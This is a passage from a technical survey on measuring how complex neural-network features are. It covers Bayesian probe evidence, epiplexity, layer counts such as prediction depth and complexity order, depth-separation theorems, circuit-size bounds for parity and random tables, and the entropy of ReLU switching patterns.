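The right-hand side is the online codelength of a Bayesian learner that updates after every label. The variational codelength is this quantity plus KL(*β* ‖ posterior), so it is longer only to the extent that *β* differs from the true posterior. For a noiseless feature and a uniform prior over *N* rules, the evidence falls to 1/*N* once the data have ruled out all but one rule. With a separate prior for each type of rule, the test features again take log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, or about 4, 10, 18 and 1,042 bits.

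For each representation, Immer and colleagues take the highest evidence of any probe in a chosen set, which includes linear and neural probes with different strengths of weight decay. They reject the idea that a linear probe measures ease of extraction, because a neural probe can have higher evidence than a linear one, and even a linear probe can be too complex for a task and overfit. In 28 language tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. A linear probe was enough for the random representations, while BERT sometimes did better with a nonlinear one. On some tasks about word forms and grammar, fastText had higher evidence than BERT.

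If Alice chooses the best probe after seeing the labels, the codelength omits the bits she would need to tell Bob which one she chose. For a set of *M* probes, this takes log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits, which is under 7 bits for a hundred probes and hardly matters when the labels take thousands. But if the set may contain any prior, it includes one that puts all its probability on the correct rule, and every noiseless feature then has an evidence of 1 and a codelength of zero. The researcher must therefore choose a small set before looking at the labels. The evidence also requires an integral over all the weights, which one can only approximate for neural probes.

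### Epiplexity and its estimation

The codes so far combine the structure in the labels with their noise. Epiplexity separates the two and limits the time available for computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines it for a random variable *X*, usually a whole data set. Among programs that can both sample from a distribution and compute probabilities within a time limit *T*, let *P*\* be the one that minimises the two-part code:

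$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

The epiplexity *S<sub>T</sub>(X)* is the length of *P*\* in bits. The remaining term, the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with *P*\*, is the time-bounded entropy *H<sub>T</sub>(X)*. Truly random bits have high Kolmogorov complexity but near-zero epiplexity, because a very short program for the uniform distribution encodes them as well as possible.

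Pseudorandom bits also have almost no epiplexity. If *T* allows any polynomial-time program, *n* pseudorandom bits have time-bounded entropy close to *n* and epiplexity close to a constant, though the same bits are simple by Levin's measure.

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice the programs are neural networks and the problem is to estimate how many bits a trained network contains. The simpler estimate comes from the online code. One trains a network on examples *Z*<sub>0</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>*M*−1</sub> and adds up how far each loss was above the loss of the final network:

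$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big).$$

This is essentially Voita and Titov's model part, and it resembles a surplus description length with the final loss as the tolerance. One repeats the calculation for networks of different sizes and training lengths that fit within the time limit, and keeps the network with the shortest total code. The estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which need not give an upper bound on the difference, and because it does not show that a program of the estimated length could run within the time limit.

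Requential coding replaces the heuristic with a message from which Bob can actually rebuild the network. It trains a student network on data that the student generates itself, under the guidance of a teacher network that only Alice has. At each step, Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to draw the same numbered list of candidate samples from the student. Alice chooses one by a rule that makes the chosen sample follow the teacher's distribution, and sends only its number. Both then train their copies of the student on that sample. Qiu and colleagues prove that a step with teacher *Q<sub>t</sub>* and student *P<sub>t</sub>* takes on average at most

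$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t) + 2\log_2\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)\big) + 5.21\ \text{bits}.$$

Suppose the student assigns an event a probability of 50% and the teacher assigns it 90%. Sending one particular outcome with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit, but the KL term is only 0.53 bit, because Alice can let Bob receive any outcome sampled from the teacher's probabilities. When student and teacher agree, the KL term is zero, however noisy the data are, whereas the expected online codelength, as Qiu and colleagues write it, still adds the full entropy of the data at every step.

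One can measure the codelength without sending anything, by sampling training data from the teacher and adding up the KL terms. If the teacher trains alongside the student, this takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. In the experiments of *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the online estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one. The two estimates correlated well, particularly among similar data sets, but this correlation isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

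The most relevant result for features comes from cellular automata, which are rows of cells set to 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random 64-cell row, networks had to predict its state after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, and the networks learned it quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling during training, so entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short to write down, and a decoder with unlimited compute could predict their results perfectly.

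### Applying epiplexity to one feature

For one feature, we need the information in the labels *Y* when the representations *X* are already available. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines this conditional version by giving the program access to *X* and counting only the bits for *Y*:

$$P^{*}_{Y\mid X} = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 P(Y\mid X)\big]\Big\}.$$

The time limit applies to each prediction of the full list of labels. Instead of limiting time, one could allow only a particular class of functions, such as those the network's next layer can compute.

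The result still depends on the number of labels, because a longer program is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds. The table below shows this effect for the test features. Its values use the separate code for each type of rule, exclude the fixed overhead of a programming language, and allow enough time for all four rules.

| Test feature | Epiplexity, 500 labels | Entropy, 500 labels | Epiplexity, 5,000 labels | Entropy, 5,000 labels |
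|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Majority of three bits | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Parity of ten bits | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Random table on ten bits | about 0 | about 500 | 1,042 | 0 |

With 500 labels, including the random table would add 1,042 bits to the program and save only 500 bits in encoding the labels. The best program therefore omits the table and guesses, so the feature has less epiplexity than a single bit. Above roughly 1,042 labels, the table saves more bits than it adds, and the random table goes from having the least epiplexity of the features to having the most.

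Low epiplexity can therefore mean that a feature is trivial, as with rule 15, or that the permitted programs cannot learn it, as with rule 30. If we allow only linear probes, the parity of ten bits has an epiplexity of about zero for any number of labels. Ranking features by epiplexity alone would put parity among the simplest, so we should report the time-bounded entropy with each score.

Allowing more computation can also lower epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, networks that predicted the final state directly had to learn the recurring patterns the rule produces and how they interact. Their epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate states did better, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. A feature can thus require a much longer description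 under a tight time limit than under a loose one, so an epiplexity score means little unless the researcher also reports the limit.

The requential code adds up to about 5 bits of overhead per training step, which is a practical problem for small features. This overhead is negligible for a language model that processes a million tokens per step, but for a single feature, a thousand steps could add about 5,000 bits to a rule that takes 18 bits to describe. A researcher can leave out the overhead and report only the sum of the KL terms, but that sum is not the length of an actual message. For ranking many features in one network, the online code with a fixed number of labels is easier to run and check, as long as the researcher reports the final loss as well as the area above it.

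## Counting the layers a feature needs

Description length measures how many bits it takes to state a rule, but not how many steps it takes to apply it. A network applies its rules layer by layer, so counting layers is a natural way to count steps. Researchers often conflate two such counts. One is the layer at which a particular network makes a feature readable, and the other is the smallest number of layers any network would need to compute the feature. The first can be larger, because a network doesn't have to compute a feature as early as possible.

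### The earliest readable layer

To find the first count, a researcher trains the same kind of probe at every layer and picks a threshold *τ* for its score. The earliest readable layer of a feature *z* is

$$\ell_\tau(z) = \min\{\,\ell : R^2_\ell(z) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

The layer-averaged score *K* averages the same measurements, so two very different features in a ten-layer network could both score 0.7. One has an *R²* that jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 8, and the other has an *R²* of 0.3 at every layer. With a threshold of 0.9, the first becomes readable at layer 8 and the second never does. But a threshold can also give the same result for features with very different *K* scores. A feature with an *R²* of 0.89 at the first seven layers and 0.91 at the last three also first becomes readable at layer 8, although its *K* is only about 0.1.

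The two scores are closely related. If the feature has unit variance and its *R²* never falls from one layer to the next, then

$$K = \int_0^1 \frac{\ell_\tau - 1}{n}\,d\tau,$$

where *n* is the number of layers and *ℓ<sub>τ</sub>* is *n* + 1 if the feature never reaches the threshold. So *K* is the earliest readable layer, rescaled and averaged over every possible threshold. Reporting *ℓ<sub>τ</sub>* at two or three thresholds takes no extra training and shows what the average hides. It can also show that a ranking depends on the threshold. If one feature has an *R²* of 0.8 from the first layer and passes 0.9 only at the ninth, while another jumps from 0 to 1 at the fifth, the first feature comes earlier at a threshold of 0.7 and later at 0.9.

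In real networks, a feature can also become harder to read in deeper layers. Random word tags, for example, were easiest to predict from ELMo's context-free word vectors and became harder to predict at each recurrent layer. For such a feature, the first layer that passes the threshold shows where it became readable, but not whether it was still readable near the output. To check that, one needs the first layer from which the score stays above the threshold.

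The count also depends on the probe. A logistic probe can read the majority of three bits before the first layer, but a least-squares probe with a threshold of 0.9 can read it only at a later layer.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use a similar count to rank images instead of features. They place nearest-neighbour probes at several layers of an image classifier, including the input and the final output. At each layer, the probe finds the 30 training images whose representations are closest to the given image's and takes their most common class. The image's prediction depth is the earliest probed layer where this class matches the network's final answer, correct or not, and still matches it at every later probed layer.

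They tested this on two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and on a fully connected network with seven hidden layers. For each network and each of four data sets, they trained 250 copies, each time holding out a random tenth of the training images. In ResNet18, the average depth increased from pictures of clothing to house numbers, then to photographs in ten classes, and then to photographs in a hundred classes. The depth of an image was consistent across random seeds, and it agreed better between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected one.

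Predictions that settled in early layers were more likely to be correct, and networks trained on other splits of the data were more likely to agree with them. The network also tended to learn images with a small prediction depth early in training. Fel and colleagues found a looser version of this pattern for features. They averaged each feature's V-information at the penultimate layer over training epochs to measure how late the feature appears, and this measure had a correlation of about 0.5 with *K*.

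The choice of probe largely determines the measured depth. Baldock and colleagues considered logistic regression, but on VGG16 it already separated the ten classes of training images perfectly after the first convolution. That layer has 65,536 activations and there are only 50,000 training images, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels. Nearest-neighbour probes have no weights to fit, and their accuracy rose more gradually with depth. They placed the probes just before each ReLU because accuracy was higher there than just after it.

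The layer at which a network's answer is settled depends on the training as well as the task. In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to distinguish horses from deer, using a very small learning rate and a loss that has no gradient once an answer is correct. The training images formed clusters by class only in the last layers, whereas standard training clustered them earlier. The unusual training also gave a worse classifier, with 69.5% accuracy against 87.6%, which may explain part of the delay, but the architecture and the task were the same in both cases. The layer can differ even for the same image. The answer for a mislabelled photograph is typically settled early if the photograph was left out of training, and late if the network was trained to fit the wrong label.

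Prediction depth could score yes-or-no features if the feature's value replaced the network's final answer. Each input would then have its own depth, and the spread of these depths would show whether a feature such as whiskers is hard in all photographs or only in some.

### Complexity order

The second way to count layers is to train new networks of several depths and find how many layers it takes to classify each image correctly. Baldock and colleagues mention this idea. They expected it to take a lot of computation but be informative, and they warned that which of two images is harder can change with depth.

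*Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) had already applied layer counts to representations. It predicts one network's representation from another's, using a model with *k* nonlinear layers, and assigns order *k* to the part that the model reconstructs. It describes *k* as "just a rough approximation of the difficulty of prediction".

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, which they first posted in 2020, start from the network's input instead. They split the representation *f(x)* at a chosen layer into components. A component *c* has complexity order *l* if some network with *l* nonlinear layers can compute it and no network with *l* − 1 can:

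$$\mathrm{order}(c) = \min\{\,l : \Phi^{(l)}(x) = c(x)\ \text{for some network } \Phi^{(l)} \text{ with } l \text{ nonlinear layers}\,\}.$$

To estimate the components, they use networks that imitate the chosen layer:

1. Freeze the original network and record *f(x)* for many inputs.
2. For each depth *l*, train an imitator Φ<sup>(*l*)</sup> on the same inputs to minimise the squared error between its output and *f(x)*.
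3. Subtract each imitator's output from that of the next deeper one. The difference is the component of order *l*.

In symbols, the component and its share of the variance are

$$c^{(l)}(x) = \Phi^{(l)}(x) - \Phi^{(l-1)}(x), \qquad \rho^{(l)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[c^{(l)}(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]},$$

where the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, and the shallowest imitator's output is itself the first component.

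Training one imitator for every depth would take too long, so Ren, Li and colleagues used six, with 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 nonlinear layers. Each component therefore covers a range of orders. The first covers orders up to 4, and the last covers orders 50 to 97. All four test features would fall into the first component if the imitators learned them.

The method describes a whole layer, but it can also be applied to a single feature. If the feature is a direction in the layer, one can project every component onto that direction and compute the shares there, so the same six imitators can be used for thousands of features. However, the imitators minimise the layer's total error, so they may fit a direction with little variance poorly. Training imitators on the feature itself avoids this problem but takes much more compute.

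The subtraction in step 3 matches the definition only if the imitators can be as wide as necessary. Suppose a network with *l* − 1 layers could compute the component of order *l*. Running it alongside the imitator with *l* − 1 layers and adding their outputs would match the deeper imitator exactly, so the shallow imitator would not have been the best of its depth. But the combined network is wider. If the width is fixed, this argument fails, and a component can be assigned a high order simply because the shallow imitator had too few units. With no limit on width, an imitator with a single hidden layer could account for almost everything, leaving almost nothing for the higher orders.

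### What the imitators found

To check that the orders follow difficulty, Ren, Li and colleagues built tasks of a chosen depth. In Task-*n*, a network learns to reproduce the output of a randomly weighted network with *n* nonlinear layers. They trained target networks on Task-0, Task-2, Task-8, Task-26 and Task-80, then decomposed what each had learned. As hoped, networks trained on the deeper tasks generally contained more complex components. However, *n* is only an upper limit on a task's order, because a random network with 80 layers may compute something that a much shallower network could also compute.

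They also analysed VGG-16 and several ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), CUB200-2011 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). They measured how reliable and useful each network's components were and how much the components overfitted. They then fitted a regression that predicts a network's accuracy from its components. These analyses test whether the decomposition is useful for describing networks, but not whether the orders are correct.

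The width of the imitators is an arbitrary choice, so Ren, Li and colleagues repeated the Task-26 analysis with imitators of different widths. The shares at each order were similar, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on one particular imitator. The result can't hold for every width, though, because a wide enough imitator with 4 layers could in principle reproduce the target by itself.

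They also acknowledge that imperfect training inflates the measured order. If the chosen layer comes after *D* nonlinear layers, it cannot contain a component of order above *D*, because the network itself computed everything in *D* layers. But training doesn't find the best possible imitator, so one with *D* layers leaves part of the representation unexplained, and the depth *D′* at which the imitation succeeds is at least *D*. The shares are therefore better for comparing networks than as absolute measurements.

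Imperfect training can also produce spurious components. Suppose two imitators of different depths have independent errors, each with 5% of the target's variance. The deeper imitator is no more accurate than the other, but the difference between their outputs has 10% of the target's variance and counts as a complex component. To estimate this noise, one can train two imitators of the same depth with different random seeds and measure how much their outputs differ.

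The earliest layer at which a linear probe reads a feature perfectly gives another upper limit on the order. If that is layer *ℓ*, then *ℓ* layers of the same width are enough to compute the feature. If imitators at least as wide as the original network need more than *ℓ* layers, the problem is how they were trained.

### Why a layer count needs a limit on width

The test features show that depth alone is a poor measure of complexity. A threshold unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. In a network of these units with a single output unit and unlimited width, one hidden layer is enough to compute any yes-or-no feature of a finite number of bits, including parity and the random table. The minimum number of hidden layers is therefore always 0 or 1, and it shows only whether a single threshold unit can compute the feature.

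Limiting the width makes the layer count more informative. The table gives the number of hidden layers needed when skip connections let every unit receive the input bits and the outputs of all units in earlier layers.

| Test feature | Unlimited width | Ten units per layer | One unit per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of three bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity of ten bits | 1 | 1 | at most 3 |
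| Random table on ten bits | 1 | at least 2 | at least 9 |

With one unit per layer, the network can find the parity by writing the number of 1s in binary. Let *S* be that number, which is between 0 and 10. The three hidden units *a*, *b* and *c* and the output compute

$$a=[S\ge 8],\quad b=[S-8a\ge 4],\quad c=[S-8a-4b\ge 2],\quad \text{output}=[S-8a-4b-2c\ge 1],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last line leaves the final binary digit of *S*, which is the parity. If *S* is 7, for example, then *a* is 0, *b* and *c* are 1, and the remainder is 1. Three layers of one unit thus replace one layer of ten.

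The random table has no such shortcut. Nine units in a row, including the output, can compute fewer than 2<sup>940</sup> of the 2<sup>1024</sup> possible tables on ten bits. Almost every table therefore needs at least ten units, nine of them hidden. A single hidden layer of ten units is too small for the same reason.

Parity now ranks as less complex than the random table, a difference that neither a linear probe nor a layer count without a width limit could show. But the ranking depends on the limit, because at 512 units per layer one hidden layer is enough for the random table and the two features tie again. Counting layers under a width limit is also close to limiting the total number of units, which is itself a measure of complexity.

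### A separation between shallow and deep networks

The case for counting layers is stronger if some functions are out of reach for shallow networks even when they are wide. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind. Their functions take *d* inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, where *d* is a power of two. With this coding, the product of several inputs is their parity. For eight inputs, an example is a weighted sum of three groups of products:

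$$x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8,\qquad x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8,\qquad x_1x_2\cdots x_8.$$

The weights give each group the same share of the variance. Ren, Wang and Lee call such functions deep quadratic, because each product comes from multiplying two products in the previous group.

A network with log<sub>2</sub> *d* + 1 layers can learn any of them efficiently. Each layer takes the raw inputs and the products kept by the previous layer, and forms every product of up to two of them. It fits a coefficient to each product in turn and discards those whose coefficient is close to zero. In the example, the first layer keeps the four pairs, the second can combine them into the two products of four, and the third can form the product of all eight. With 1,024 inputs, each layer tests about 2.1 million candidates, far fewer than the 2<sup>1024</sup> possible products of the inputs. The number of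 examples needed and the running time grow only as a power of *d*.

Shallow networks cannot even approximate these functions under certain assumptions. If the function has a root-mean-square size of 1, the error is at least 1/4 for all sufficiently large *d*, provided that:

- The number of layers stays fixed as *d* grows, and the width grows no faster than a power of *d*.
- No weight matrix stretches any vector by more than a factor of *d<sup>c</sup>*, where *c* is a very small constant that depends on the number of layers. The output weights have a norm of at most 1.
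- The activation functions are smooth in a strong sense, which holds for the sigmoid, tanh and GELU but not for ReLU or threshold units.

The proof replaces each activation function with a polynomial and shows that, under these assumptions, the shallow network is close to a polynomial of degree far below √*d*. At least a third of the target's variance lies in products of √*d* or more inputs, which are uncorrelated with any polynomial of lower degree.

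The positive half of the result also has limits. The learner trains one layer at a time by coordinate descent, and its layers multiply values directly. Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained network into a more ordinary one, but they leave end-to-end gradient training and standard architectures to future work. The learner also needs the target to contain the intermediate products. If the target were only the product of all *d* inputs, no pair would correlate with it, so the first layer would have no pair to keep. The parity of ten bits has the same problem. Ren, Wang and Lee note that a parity of half the inputs is hard for certain gradient-based methods, even if the target also contains each input as a separate term. The proof that depth helps learning therefore applies to features whose partial results are visible in the labels, but not to parity on its own.

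The negative half depends heavily on the limit on weights. An appendix to the paper shows that one unit with a cosine activation can compute the parity of any *k* inputs. Give each input a weight of π/2, and

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k}{2}-\frac{\pi}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_i\Big)$$

is 1 if an even number of the inputs are −1 and −1 otherwise. The weight vector has length (π/2)√*k*, which is about 5 for ten inputs. A deep quadratic function contains only *d* − 1 products, so a single hidden layer with *d* − 1 cosine units computes it exactly. That network is narrow enough and smooth enough to meet the other assumptions, and only the size of its weights rules it out.

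Some limit on the weights is reasonable, since Ren, Wang and Lee point out that standard initialisation keeps the stretching factor below a constant when neighbouring layers have similar widths. But the theorem's limit is very strict at realistic sizes. With two hidden layers, *c* must be below 1/4096, so even a stretching factor of 2 is permitted only when *d* exceeds 2<sup>4096</sup>. The theorem applies as the input grows without bound, and gives no layer count for a feature of twenty bits or for a whisker detector. To estimate those counts, a researcher has to train imitators, and should report their width, activation function and weight penalty along with the order, since changing any of them can change how many layers a feature appears to need.

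## Counting the operations in the circuit that computes a feature

Counting layers under a width limit is close to counting units, so one could also count a computation's operations directly. Theorists do this with Boolean circuits, in which each gate takes two bits, each from the input or an earlier gate, and outputs one bit. The last gate outputs the feature. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A feature's circuit size is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it, and its circuit depth is the depth of the shallowest one, which may be a different circuit.

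Both numbers depend on which gates are allowed. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) allows any function of two bits as a gate, while *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) allows only AND, OR and NOT. Exclusive-or, which is 1 when two bits differ, is a single gate in the first set but takes four gates from the second, as (*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*). Every function of two bits can be built from at most four AND, OR and NOT gates, so switching between the two sets changes a circuit's size by at most a constant factor.

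If any two-input gate is allowed, the single bit needs no gates. The majority of three bits needs four, for example *b* XOR ((*a* XOR *b*) AND (*b* XOR *c*)). The parity of ten bits needs nine XOR gates, and pairing up the bits and then the results gives a depth of 4. Any circuit whose output depends on all ten bits needs at least nine gates, and the output of a depth-3 circuit can depend on at most eight bits. Parity therefore has the lowest gate count and depth possible for a feature that depends on all ten bits, although a linear probe can't read it at all.

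### Bounding the random table by counting circuits

The random table has no rule from which to build a small circuit, but that doesn't prove that no small circuit exists. The proof comes from counting. With 60 gates and ten input bits, each gate has 16 possible functions and at most 70 possible sources for each of its two inputs. The number of circuits is at most

$$(16\cdot 70\cdot 70)^{60}\approx 2^{976}.$$

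Circuits of 60 gates can compute fewer than one in 2<sup>48</sup> of the 2<sup>1024</sup> possible truth tables on ten bits, so a random table almost always needs more than 60 gates.

This estimate is low because it counts the same circuit again whenever someone numbers its gates differently. It also includes useless gates, such as those that ignore one of their inputs. One can remove negations as well, by adjusting the later gates so that every gate outputs 0 when all the input bits are 0. That leaves five useful types of gate, and the number of tables that need exactly *s* gates is at most

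$$2\cdot\frac{\left(5\binom{s+9}{2}\right)^{s}}{(s-1)!}.$$

For *s* = 104 this is about 2<sup>1011</sup>, so fewer than one table in 8,000 has a circuit of 104 gates or fewer. The depth has a similar bound. A circuit of depth 7 can be written as a tree with at most 127 gates and 128 places for an input bit, so circuits of this depth can compute at most 2<sup>934</sup> functions. Nearly every random table therefore needs a depth of at least 8.

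A circuit of 505 gates is enough to compute any table on ten bits. It uses 124 gates to compute all the functions of the last three bits, up to negation. The other seven bits then select the right function using 127 switches of three gates each. The smallest circuit for a typical random table therefore has between 105 and 505 gates.

The counting argument is due to Claude Shannon. *A Variant of the VC-dimension* gives the general result that almost all functions of *n* bits need circuits of size about 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*, which is about 102 for ten bits. The argument is closely related to codelength, because a circuit is also a description of the feature, and a random table has no short description.

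### Threshold gates

Two-input gates are a poor model of a neuron, which can take thousands of inputs. A threshold circuit is a closer model because its gates, the threshold units from the previous section, can take any number of inputs. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) restates two classical results about threshold units. One unit can compute the majority of any number of bits, and one hidden layer can compute parity with a number of units proportional to the number of bits.

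The ten-unit construction for parity described earlier works by counting the 1s. With *S* for their number and one bracket for each hidden unit, the output is

$$[S\ge 1]-[S\ge 2]+[S\ge 3]-\dots-[S\ge 10].$$

If *S* is 3, the first three terms give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the rest are 0. If *S* is 4, the sum is 0. Ten ReLU units can do the same, because *S* − 2 ReLU(*S* − 1) + 2 ReLU(*S* − 2) − … alternately rises and falls by 1 each time *S* increases by 1.

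| Test feature | Two-input gates | Depth with two-input gates | Threshold gates, at most one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of three bits | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Parity of ten bits | 9 | 4 | 11 are enough |
| Random table on ten bits | at least 105 for nearly all | at least 8 for nearly all | between 12 and about 513 for nearly all |

The four test features keep their order here, but other features don't. The feature that is 1 when at least six of ten bits are 1 needs one threshold gate, while parity needs more than one. With two-input gates, parity needs nine and this feature needs at least ten. A nine-gate circuit that depends on all ten bits uses each bit only once, so some gate has to merge two of them into a single bit. That bit can't distinguish between zero, one and two 1s, and the rest of the circuit needs that distinction to compute the feature.

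Allowing gates to read many inputs helps only with some types of gate. If the hidden layer consists of AND gates that can read any number of bits or their negations, and the output is an OR, computing the parity of ten bits takes 512 hidden gates, one for each pattern with an odd number of 1s. Ten threshold units can compute the same function. An operation count therefore means little without a list of the permitted operations, and for a neural network that list should resemble what its units compute.

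### Why the smallest circuit is rarely known

Shannon's argument shows that hard functions are common, but it doesn't identify any. Proving that a particular function is hard requires ruling out every small circuit that might compute it. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* reports that the best known lower bounds on circuit size for explicit functions grow only in proportion to *n*, and those on depth only as the logarithm of *n*. In 2021 the best size bound was barely above 3*n*.

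The usual technique for proving a lower bound on circuit size is gate elimination. One fixes an input bit to 0 or 1, shows that this makes several gates redundant, and repeats this until no inputs remain. If each step removes at least three gates, a circuit with *n* inputs must have at least about 3*n* gates. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension*, the gate-elimination arguments behind the 3*n* result cannot prove a bound as high as 5*n*. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) reports that restricting circuits to logarithmic depth had not produced a stronger bound on size.

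Progress since then has been slow. *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves a bound of about 2.4 gates per input bit for a problem that most theorists expect to need circuits of exponential size. Its references include bounds of 3.1*n* and 4*n* for other functions. Exhaustive search isn't practical either, since the simple count above allows about 2<sup>276</sup> circuits with only twenty gates.

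Upper bounds are much easier to get, because any circuit that computes the feature provides one, including a circuit that a researcher finds inside a trained network. If 300 units compute a whisker detector, then 300 units are enough, but fewer might be too. A network that memorised parity as a table would use 512 hidden units, so a researcher who traced them correctly would still overstate the number needed by a factor of about fifty. The bound also holds only at the accuracy with which the 300 units reproduce the feature, so the error should be reported with the count.

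A feature can have a small circuit and still be hard to learn. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study the parity of *k* bits hidden among *D*. If the relevant bits are known, a network needs only a number of hidden units proportional to *k*, however large *D* is. The paper also considers a learner that receives gradients with an error of up to *τ* and can't change its first layer if every gradient it receives is zero. To learn the parity for a fixed *k* above 2, its first layer must have an effective width of at least the order of *D*<sup>*k*−2</sup>*τ*<sup>2</sup> before training. Effective width is the number of independent directions needed to approximate all the layer's units. Below that width, different parities can all produce zero gradients, so the first layer never changes. The constants depend on *k*, so the theorem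 can't be used to calculate the width needed for ten bits out of twenty.

### Turning an algorithm into a network

When a feature has a known algorithm, Kratsios and colleagues show how to turn that algorithm into a bound on the size of a network. They object to the usual practice of predicting network size from a function's smoothness. A square root can be computed in a few steps, but by that standard √*x* is as hard as a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged track of a randomly moving particle, because both are equally rough at their roughest points.

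They describe an algorithm as a circuit whose gates act on real numbers, such as additions, multiplications or maxima. To compile it, they replace each gate with a small piece of network that imitates the gate, and keep the wiring. If the circuit computes a function to within *ε*, the network computes it to within 2*ε*. Suppose the gates are additions and multiplications with at most *k* inputs, and the circuit has a single output, depth Δ, at most Υ gates side by side and *E* wires. Up to constant factors, the network then has

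- Δ log *k* layers,
- a width of *d* + Υ + *E*, where *d* is the number of inputs,
- *d*<sub>0</sub> + (Υ + *E*)Δ*k* nonzero weights, where *d*<sub>0</sub> counts the input copies that the circuit uses.

Parity fits this form because it is the product of ten inputs, each coded as 1 or −1. Computing this product takes nine multiplications in four stages, so the number of layers in the network is at most a constant multiple of four.

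Other gates lead to larger bounds. With maxima, the bound on the number of layers includes a factor that can grow as *k*<sup>Δ</sup>. Counting operations can still give much better bounds than smoothness does. For the shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in a graph of fixed size, the number of nonzero weights grows only as log(1/*ε*), while the general bound for equally smooth functions grows as a power of 1/*ε*, with an exponent proportional to the square of the number of vertices.

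Kratsios and colleagues count real-number operations and leave out the precision of the weights and training time. The size bounds also assume that at least one activation function in the network is not piecewise linear, so they do not cover plain ReLU networks, which the researchers regard as well understood. The theorem is only as useful as the algorithm supplied, so it helps with parity or shortest paths but not with recognising whiskers, for which nobody has a short algorithm.

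### The entropy of nonlinearity

In *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, Janik and Witaszczyk (2020) proposed a measure for trained networks inspired by circuit complexity. They argue that linear operations should not count, because composing linear maps gives another linear map. A ReLU unit is linear when it is on and outputs zero when it is off, so its nonlinearity comes from switching between these states.

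For each unit *k* in a layer, let *z<sub>k</sub>* be 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The complexity of a layer with *C* units is the entropy of the whole pattern of switches over the data:

$$H(Z_L) = -\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_C\in\{0,1\}} p(z_1,\dots,z_C)\,\log_2 p(z_1,\dots,z_C).$$

A unit that is always on or always off adds nothing, while one that is on half the time and switches independently of the others adds 1 bit. Two units that always switch together add no more than one of them would.

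With 64 units there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible patterns, too many to estimate the entropy by counting how often each occurs. Janik and Witaszczyk train a classifier to predict each unit's switch from the switches of earlier units, then sum its cross-entropy losses on held-out data. With unlimited data, this sum is an upper bound on the entropy. In a convolutional layer, they treat every image position as a separate example, so *C* is the number of channels.

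They trained the same architecture, a ResNet-56, on data sets of varying difficulty. On coloured handwritten digits, the entropy per unit stayed fairly flat from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose with depth and then fell in the last layers. To compare data sets, they averaged the entropy per unit over the last block of layers, and found higher values for harder data sets. Cutting the images into squares and shuffling the pieces raised the average further. Of all the networks, the three that memorised random labels had the highest entropy, and the two that failed to memorise them had the lowest.

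The increase came from the units switching more independently, not from their being on closer to half the time. Units in the last block were already on about half the time on average, even for the easiest data. Janik and Witaszczyk measured the units' total correlation (the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy) as a share of that sum. This share was lower for harder data sets, and during training it fell roughly as a power of the number of epochs.

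These results describe layers and tasks, but not single features. They also depend on how the network performs the computation. When the ten counting units compute parity, the pattern of switches depends only on the number of 1s, and its entropy is 2.7 bits. When 512 units that each detect one odd pattern compute the same feature, the entropy is 5.5 bits. The random table, computed with one unit for each row that holds a 1, also has an entropy of about 5.5 bits. So the entropy of nonlinearity measures how varied a layer's switching is, but not how many operations a feature needs. The definition works for any group of units, so one could compute the entropy for only the units that produce a given feature, but one would first have to identify those units.

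### When every neuron serves every feature

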